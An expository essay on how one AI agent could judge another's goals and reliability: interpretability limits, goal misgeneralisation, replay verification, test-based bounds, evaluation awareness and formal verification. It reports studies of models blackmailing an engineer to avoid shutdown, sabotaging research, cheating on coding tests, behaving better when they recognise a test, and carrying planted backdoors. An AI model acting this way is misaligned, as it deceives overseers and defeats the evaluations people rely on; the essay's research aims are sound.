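Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behavior, but a complete inspection also reveals the mechanism. An agent with a fixed habit might keep the truce without computing the consequences. A planner would estimate the value of keeping it and the value of breaking it, then compare the two. An inspector could look for those estimates in the activations, change one, and see whether the choice flips. The perverse planner would be harder to tell from the perfect one, because picking the larger of 1 and 0 is the same operation as picking the smaller of −1 and 0 with the signs reversed, but a definition can settle that ambiguity.

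This is a good objection, provided that an inspector can find one correct description of the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one description can meet the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted the units in each of the 85 as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

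Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, and another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compared the outputs. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

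As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, though only up to about four functions. Keeping only the interpretations with the fewest parts still left more than one.

These numbers overstate the problem for an inspector looking for goals. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself is not necessarily the one that computes it in the intact network, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The explanations also differ over how the network computes XOR, and many different mechanisms could serve the same goal. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a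 unique explanation. Still, their result gives reason to doubt that examining a network's weights will be enough to identify its goals. An inspector who finds a planner in the weights has to show that a habit would not fit them just as well.

### What did the maze-walker want?

Arghal and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through small mazes, also tested how it responded to keys. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the target square, and the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

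It is tempting to say that the model wanted the key. The 75% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random wrong move will often happen to lead towards the key. The two-route maze is more persuasive, since a model with no interest in keys might be expected to take each route about half the time. Even if the attraction is real, several explanations fit:

- The model wants the key a little. It usually takes it when it is free, and seldom when it costs extra steps.
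- It wants only the square, but suspects that it may need the key later.
- It has a habit of moving towards keys, which it acquired from text about games and which sometimes interferes with its planning.

Arghal and colleagues lean towards the last of these, and suggest that the goal in the prompt may conflict with associations from training. The second explanation involves a false belief. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment is known and only the goal is unknown, but McGregor and colleagues vary both together, which suits such a case better.

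Inspecting the model's activations did not settle the question. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that read information out of activations. One probe labelled each cell of the maze as the agent, the target, a wall or open floor, but had no label for keys. It was right about 75% of the time before the model had reasoned about its move. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, this probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five all right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These results show that the activations contain a rough map and a partial plan, but both would look much the same whether the model wanted the key, thought it might need it or was merely distracted by it.

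Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the model wants the key, it should give up on it as the detour gets longer. If it thinks it might need the key, it should stop pursuing it when told plainly that the maze contains no doors. If it is acting out of habit, it might keep going for the key in both cases.

### Goals that agree in training

Training creates the same ambiguity in reverse. Several goals could earn the same reward, so a programmer who knows the reward still doesn't know which goal the model will acquire. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent generally still ran to the end of the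 level, dodging obstacles competently. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent's skills carry over to new situations but it pursues a goal other than the intended one.

The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin rather than the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. But the training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to them. An inspector looking for the agent's values would naturally examine the critic first, and would have inferred a goal that was neither the programmer's nor the one guiding the agent's movements.

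Another of their agents earned reward only for opening chests, but it learned to collect the keys it needed to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather keys it could not use. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere in the level.

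Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the general problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training is ambiguous between two goals, U and V, if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and the two goals diverge sharply elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that pursues V when its makers wanted U. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the goal a model acquires depends on those biases.

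Language models show the same effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. A model could follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, or hire the cheapest crew. Before teaching the task, the researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same crew, so nobody could have predicted from the examples alone what either copy would do when the two conflicted. When they later did, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

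Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. After this training, a model that had read the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it knew the rules about as well as the version that followed the charter, and was about as likely to claim that it preferred them to profit.

Baines and colleagues ran into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with some of their models. After reinforcement learning, a model that had read the charter documents would often reason about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then pick the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. It might have been a poor planner with the goal of following the charter, or a good planner with the goal of saving money. Their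 main experiments used one invented setting and mostly a single training run for each condition, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

### Underdetermined or merely unknown

No amount of evidence about behavior can distinguish a reward from the same reward doubled, or the perfect keeper of the truce from the perverse one. A party that cares only about what its counterpart does can choose between such interpretations by convention and lose nothing, as long as nobody alters the counterpart. If somebody replaces part of it, an inspector with the weights can at least check how the new part uses the old numbers.

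For the CoinRun agent, by contrast, the evidence existed, but someone had to collect it. Although the reward left open what the agent would learn, the finished weights determined what it would do when the coin moved, and testing it on one altered level was enough to find out. The same is true of the charter and profit models, and probably of the model that collected useless keys.

An experiment can sometimes distinguish a goal from a habit. A model trained on programming tasks may learn to cheat, for example by marking difficult tests to be skipped. It may do this out of habit or because it believes cheating will earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell: train copies of the model on documents that give them different beliefs about what the grader rewards, then check whether their behaviour changes accordingly. In two models that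 had learned to cheat during training, behaviour depended more on these beliefs after that training than before it.

In all these experiments, the researchers started with an idea of what the rival goal might be. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they knew it had always been at the end of the level in training, and Baines and colleagues had planted both motives. An inspector examining somebody else's model has no such starting point, and two goals that differ only in one rare circumstance will look the same until somebody thinks to test the model in that circumstance.

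## Predicting an agent by running a copy of it

An agent that has a counterpart's weights can run a copy of the counterpart in the situation they are about to face and see what the copy does. The agent may then be able to decide whether to trust the counterpart without knowing what it wants. This works equally well whether the counterpart plans, acts from habit or works in a way nobody understands, because the agent doesn't need to know why the weights produce a given output. The ability to make such predictions is the strongest argument for transparency between trained models.

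### When a copy gives the exact answer

In one kind of sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer sends every agent the same description of the item, and each agent then bids once. An inspector who has a rival's weights, instructions and memory can predict its bid by giving a copy of it the same description.

To predict the decision exactly, the inspector has to know the whole input, including punctuation. It also has to know the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, because language models usually pick each word by a weighted draw. The arithmetic has to come out the same on both machines. There can be only one decision to predict, since a second would depend on what happened after the first. Finally, the rival can't be running a copy of the inspector at the same time, or each simulation would contain the other.

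An inspector without the seed can still make a good forecast by running the copy many times with different seeds. If the copy bids above 50 in 300 of 1,000 runs, the chance of such a bid is about 30%.

Arithmetic can make a copy behave differently from the original because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two graphics processors may split a long sum differently and get totals that differ in the last digit. This usually has no effect, but when two candidate words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

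### Checking what a model has already done

These conditions are easiest to meet after the agent has acted, when both the input and the output are on record. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) uses such records to check whether an agent produced its output with the model it claims to have used. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. A checker can therefore give an identical model the prompt and the first 700 tokens of an answer, with the same settings and seed, and compare the next 50 tokens it generates with those the agent delivered.

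In one test, the open model Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write a 792-token answer to a financial problem. Checking the answer by regenerating only its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, 12.41 times faster. The speedup comes from checking less of the answer, so it was only 1.62 times when the last 400 tokens were regenerated.

A cheat might alter one short passage and hope that the checker looks elsewhere. Chong and colleagues therefore have several checkers choose passages at random. If an answer has k segments, of which f are altered, and each of q checkers tests r segments, the chance that at least one checker finds an alteration is

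P(detect) = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. With 2 altered segments out of 20, ten checkers who test one segment each will catch the cheat 65% of the time. If they test two each, the figure is 88%.

When Chong and colleagues generated an answer on one type of graphics processor and checked it on another, the check failed although nobody had cheated. All parties therefore need identical hardware and software.

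A successful check is good evidence that the agent ran the stated model on the stated prompt with the stated settings. It can expose a supplier who charges for an expensive model but secretly runs a cheap one, or who inserts a sentence into the output. It isn't evidence of good intentions, because a treacherous model's output can be reproduced as exactly as an honest one's. A party to a truce can use the check to confirm that the model that passed the inspection is still the one making the decisions.

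### What a million clean runs are worth

A party to a long truce cannot list every situation in advance, but it can sample them. Suppose an inspector draws n situations at random, runs a copy in each, and never sees it break the truce. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

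A million clean runs therefore put the upper bound on the failure rate at about three per million, which allows about 30 failures over ten million real interactions. The true number may be zero, but the inspector would need 30 million clean runs to lower that bound to one failure. Thirty failures may be tolerable in a shop's chatbot, but a single failure could end a truce.

The bound also assumes that the inspector draws its tests independently from the same mix of situations that the counterpart will face in use. If a model breaks a truce only when it reads a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one conversation in ten million, the model will pass a million random tests about 90% of the time. An enemy who learned the phrase could then make the model break the truce as often as they wanted.

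Real models do have odd triggers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The researchers traced this to faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look for faint signs that an English speaker's first language was not English. A tester would probably not think to list those signs in advance.

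An inspector can concentrate on situations where betrayal would benefit the agent, or use the weights to search for inputs that make betrayal more likely. This should find failures faster than random sampling, but if the inspector finds none, the 3/n formula does not apply, because the situations were not a random sample.

Another option is to restrict the inputs. Suppose two agents agree to communicate only by naming one of ten prices in each of four rounds. The counterpart can then face at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 different sequences of offers, and an inspector can run a copy on every one. If the counterpart always picks its most likely response, without randomness, these runs show what it will do in that negotiation. But the number of cases grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of the small bidding network's ten inputs could take 100 values, there would be 10^20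 combinations, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Restriction also reduces flexibility, since parties generally need to be able to describe unforeseen events to each other to deal with them.

### Inputs that nobody has written yet

An inspector controls, at best, only its own messages to the counterpart, which also hears from its owner, its suppliers and the inspector's rivals. If two firms' agents have agreed not to undercut each other's delivery times, a third firm might offer one of them a better contract for breaking the agreement. The inspector can invent such offers to test on a copy, but it doesn't know what the third firm will write.

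The third firm may even have an advantage. If the counterpart shows its weights to all its partners, the third firm can run copies too. It can privately try a million offers on them and send only the one that works. Tests on ordinary messages are weak evidence of how the counterpart will respond to a message selected this way.

Logs of the counterpart's real dealings would help. Its owner could hand them over, and the inspector could rerun them with a few details changed. Real logs contain offers that no tester would have thought of, and they resemble future use more closely than invented cases do. Deterministic replay can confirm that the logged outputs came from the model, but not that the log is complete. The owner has a reason to leave out anything embarrassing, and the counterpart's other partners may object to the inspector reading their messages.

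The parties could instead wait until the input exists. They might agree that, before the counterpart acts on certain matters, the inspector receives everything the counterpart has received and runs a copy of the counterpart on it. The inspector then has to predict only a single decision from a known input, rather than make an open-ended forecast. This is slow and exposes third parties' messages, and it works only if something prevents the counterpart from acting before the copy has finished.

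### Changes after the inspection

A copy made in January has the instructions, memory, tools and weights that the agent had in January. Small changes to any of these can greatly change the agent's behaviour. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They note that this behaviour is brittle.

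In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a staged opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. They suspect that under another name the model was less attached to the character it learned in safety training, and fell back on what it had read about AIs in fiction.

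Tools can have a similar effect. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it did not prepare Claude 4 to act as an agent that could send emails by itself. An inspector who tested a copy only in conversation could also have failed to predict how the model would act with tools.

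Further training can change a model more thoroughly, as Baines and colleagues showed in their charter experiment. Memory is a subtler problem, because an agent that keeps notes writes part of its own future input. By March, the inspector's copy lacks two months of notes, some of which may record grievances against the inspector.

An owner can agree to freeze the weights, and the inspector can check this before each interaction by comparing fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from all the weights. If any weight had changed, the fingerprint would almost certainly differ. The owner can also disclose new instructions and notes as they appear, so that the inspector can update its copy and test it again. But freezing the weights prevents repairs as well as harmful changes, and a test with this month's notes doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave with next month's notes.

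### Tests that the model recognises

A copy predicts the agent poorly if it can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments in which a model in a fictional company could do harm, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

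Claude Sonnet 4.5 later scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research priorities, attributes this to the model having recognised the tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to Anthropic having trained the model on invented scenarios similar to the blackmail test. In situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Both explanations may be correct, and either way the perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would behave in new situations.

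A model may recognize a test without writing that it does, which leaves the inspector without a warning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such unstated recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English. They translated the activations at fifty random points in each response and counted the model as aware if any translation referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten evaluations it never mentioned a test. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a translation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

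The measure is rough. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because it sampled only fifty points in a response thousands of tokens long. Recognition can also be harmless, since a model that recognises a programming benchmark still has to solve the problem. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, gives the recognition rate as 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

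A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, provides more direct evidence of changed behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which the model was given a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If an inspector's simulation of Fable 5.2 were as obviously a test as that line made the task, the inspector would predict a rate of 7% when the actual rate was closer to 34%. The rate in real use could be higher still, because the model may have suspected a test even without the line.

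Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include a broader measure. For Claude Mythos 5.2, auditors used interpretability tools to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, and found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), who quotes the card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that it gives little or no indication of how far awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. An inspector would need to know both to correct a forecast.

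Models may also be giving fewer written clues. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The best way to keep a copy from behaving differently under test is to rerun a real situation exactly. The copy then receives the same input as the original and, if the arithmetic is reproducible, computes the same activations, so it cannot distinguish the rerun from the real situation. If it suspects a test, the original did too. The copy can behave differently only once the inspector changes the situation or has to invent what happens next.

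When a test has to include something invented, making it more realistic helps a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness of being tested was the same or lower in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

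An inspector with the weights can also try to suppress the suspicion directly. The inspector records how the activations differ between a prompt that announces a test and a similar one that doesn't, then subtracts some of that difference while the copy runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents Anthropic's use of this technique on Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful interpretability research. On Opus 4.6, the technique reduced both spoken and unspoken awareness in the three evaluations where there was much to reduce. But the altered copy is no longer exact, so if it misbehaves, the inspector has to ask whether it did so because it lost its suspicion or because the intervention damaged something else.

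An agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested may help the inspector. If the agent behaves well whenever it might be in a test, and can never rule a test out, it will also behave well in real dealings. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act, Anthropic asks Claude to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. The danger arises when the agent can be sure that nobody is testing it.

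### A real chance to gain by betrayal

A counterpart has most reason to break an agreement when it would gain a great deal and get away with it, but this case is hard to test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers an AI that might escape human control. He uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which it could really succeed. Its developers need it to refuse in those situations, but a test with a real chance to escape would end in catastrophe if the AI took it, and a fake chance is not a dangerous input. They therefore have to extrapolate from safe situations to dangerous ones and be right the first time, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

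Running a copy avoids this if the inspector can write down the whole dangerous input in advance, since a betrayal inside a simulation harms nobody. But a real chance at a decisive advantage would probably come with months of correspondence, live web searches, replies from real people, and messages signed with a key that only the owner holds. The inspector would have to fake all of this, and a capable model could check it for mistakes. If the copy then kept the agreement, the inspector wouldn't know whether it was loyal or had noticed a mistake in the simulation.

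Agents with less at stake than Carlsmith's developers can run some tests for real. One agent could leave something worth 10 units unguarded and see whether the other takes it. But an agent that would betray its partner only for 1,000 units would pass every such test, and catching it with a real temptation would require putting 1,000 units at risk.

Carlsmith's own approach has four steps. Developers first make sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and then that it isn't faking good conduct on those inputs to mislead them. Next, they study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another until they can predict how it will behave on dangerous inputs. Lastly, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Carlsmith thinks the last step may be fairly straightforward, but that the other three are deeply difficult and will need significant scientific progress,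 perhaps much of it from AI researchers.

This approach doesn't require a full understanding of the AI's goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations can still be safe if it follows instructions on the inputs that matter. By the same reasoning, a party to a truce can tolerate strange behaviour from its counterpart in situations that will never arise. It still needs evidence about how the counterpart will behave in situations that will arise, including some it can't recreate in a test.

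### Does good conduct carry over?

Researchers can study this without staging a catastrophe by training a model in one kind of situation and testing it in another. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 staged chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of runs. After they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%. Training it on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethical obligations reduced the rate to about 3%.

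The most efficient training material was quite unlike the tests: conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as about 85 million tokens of simulated temptations, and the resulting model also had the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour on a broader audit. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Further tests showed that the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

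In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Good conduct did carry over in these cases, but they don't show that it usually does. Lindsey, who works at the same company as most of Kutasov's team, wrote seven months later that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. New failures also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when they acted as agents. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the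 temptations staged by Kutasov and colleagues, but they say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the training material. A model trained on simulated temptations and a model trained on ethical advice can both score nearly perfectly on the blackmail test, but the second is more likely to behave safely in other situations. An inspector choosing between them would want the owner's training records, which are not part of the program, the hardware or the weights. Without those records, the inspector's best option is to write tests unlike anything the owner is likely to have used in training.

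## What can be proved about a network from its weights

A proof about every input would close the gaps that testing leaves. If an inspector proves from the weights that no input makes the auction agent bid above its budget, then no trigger phrase can make it do so, even one an attacker has searched for. The agent also can't evade the proof by recognising a test, because the inspector doesn't have to run the agent. But the proof covers only that property and those weights.

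### A proof in two pieces

The units of the small bidding network replace a negative total z with zero. Engineers call this function, max(0, z), ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A unit is on when z is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x always lies between 0 and 3, and the inspector wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Trying x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would leave gaps. But the graph of f can bend only where a unit switches on or off. Between those points it is a straight line, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends. Inside this range the only bend is at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, which leaves two pieces to check:

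- From 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x. The values at the ends are 0 and 1.
- From 1 to 3, both units are on, so f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The values at the ends are 1 and −1.

None of these values is above 1, so the output never exceeds 1. Two short calculations have dealt with infinitely many inputs.

The same approach works in principle for every ReLU network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) translates a network into a logical formula, in which each unit becomes the statement "either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z". The inspector adds the property to be checked, and an algorithm can always determine whether the resulting formula is true. The property must be one that linear inequalities can express, but this includes more than upper limits. An inspector could check that a bidder's offer stays the same when only the rival's identity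 changes, or that a retrained network makes the same choices as its predecessor over a given range of inputs.

### Why the work grows so fast

A network with n units has up to 2^n patterns of on and off units. Some networks produce all of them, such as one that gives each of its n inputs its own unit, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and so on, because each input can be positive or negative regardless of the others. With 300 units, such a network has about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

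If a network has only one layer of units, having few inputs limits how many patterns of active and inactive units can occur. The bidding network's 1,000 units have about 10^301 conceivable patterns, but its ten inputs can produce at most about 2.7 × 10^23 of them. This limit does not hold for networks with more layers. The function g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying g twice gives two peaks, and applying it three times gives four. Applying it thirty times takes only 60 units and one input, but the resulting graph has more than a billion straight pieces.

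Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a violation once they have the input that causes it, but no known method finds such inputs quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logical formula. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) does this with a single input between 0 and 1, which can represent a choice of true or false for every variable in the formula. The network's output reaches 0 for an input whose choices make the formula true, and stays at ½ or above for all inputs if no choices do. A fast way to verify that such outputs never fall below ½ would therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true.

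Real networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that violates the property being checked, initially allowing units to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these errors one by one, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has to. Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 units. They proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units.

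Other tools save time by calculating only bounds. In the two-unit example, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so f can be at most 3 − 2 × 0 = 3. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because no single x makes the first output 3 and the second 0. Cutting the range into 300 slices and bounding each separately lowers the bound to 1.01.

Language models are harder to verify. Most are transformers, which use a step called attention to decide how much each earlier word should count. Attention usually relies on softmax, an exponential formula whose graph is curved. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), this curvature is why transformers remain "stubbornly harder" to verify than other networks. The paper gives a way to calculate the exact worst case for one part of an attention step, and the calculation took less than a tenth of a second in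 small experiments. A full language model chains together many such steps, and the uncertainty accumulates.

### What the general theorems cover

The best-known limit on verification is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that opens a safe if it solves a puzzle. The program is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution. A method that could judge all such programs could also tell whether any computation will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed that no method can do that. In one version, the program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Proving this program harmless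 would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when the paper appeared.

Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, and a reader can easily check facts about its text, such as its length. The theorem also concerns all programs at once, so the behaviour of a particular program may still be provable. The ten-line bidder was written in Python, a language to which the theorem fully applies, but a reader could still prove that it never bids above its budget. The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory.

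Whether it applies to transformers depends on that last assumption. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that an idealised transformer can carry out any computation a program can, if its text can grow without limit. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports only one such result for transformers with truly uniform softmax attention. That result needs numbers whose precision grows with the length of the computation, but real chips store numbers with a fixed number of digits.

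An agent that calls its model repeatedly and keeps notes is closer to a general program than the model alone. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even networks only four units wide become Turing-complete when run repeatedly, meaning they can carry out any computation. A network with fixed precision that only feeds its own output back to itself must eventually repeat a state, but an agent that can always add more storage need not. The parties can deal with this by limiting how long the agent runs. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every such rule decidable, but that a checker that is always right must sometimes run the program for nearly the whole limit.

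Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove a more directly relevant result for transformers in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. They consider a simplified kind in which each position in the text attends to exactly one other, and ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. An inspector might similarly ask whether any text makes a component output "betray". The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, even with fixed-precision numbers.

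Their proof depends on very long texts. A small transformer can check that a text counts correctly up to a very large number, and accept only texts that finish the count. The shortest text it accepts can have more than 2^(2^n) symbols, while the transformer's size grows only moderately with n. For n = 6, that is about 18 quintillion symbols. A model limited to a million words of input could never receive such a text, so a realistic input limit removes this source of difficulty. The difficulty that Katz and colleagues identified remains, because it arises even with a few inputs in a small range.

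### Does it follow that nobody can verify alignment?

Several papers argue from these theorems that nobody can verify that an AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. An early example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), used computability theory to show that no general method can tell whether a sufficiently powerful system will cause harm.

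In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) counts a system as safe only if someone has proved that it cannot cause a catastrophe on any possible input, and argues that checking this is intractable in the worst case. Yao concludes that no AI system can be safety-critical in the engineering sense, because engineers would have to list every way it could fail. This is hard to reconcile with the aircraft networks, which were prototypes for a safety-critical job and which Katz and colleagues proved useful things about. Yao could point out that nobody had listed every way those networks might fail, but nobody has done that for bridges or hand-written software either, and engineers still certify both against the failures they can specify.

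A hardness theorem shows that any method will be slow or wrong for *some* systems, but the counterpart may not be one of them. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". It comes from programs designed to cause it, such as one that obtains the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite.

Access to the weights is less reassuring when the counterpart's owner may have something to hide. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple networks can plant a trigger that no efficient method can detect, even by examining the weights. Their proof covers networks with a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, so it doesn't show that triggers in large language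 models are equally well hidden. An inspector could trust only networks it had proved free of triggers, but it would then have to reject honest networks of this type too, because it couldn't distinguish them from those with triggers.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method of verification can be sound (never approve a misaligned system), complete (never reject an aligned one) and fast at once. An inspector deciding whom to rely on mainly needs soundness, so rejecting some honest agents may be acceptable. If it can't verify one agent, it can deal with another, or ask the owner for a version that is easier to check. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about gatekeepers, who need only a checkable list that includes every program they must allow and none they must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program.

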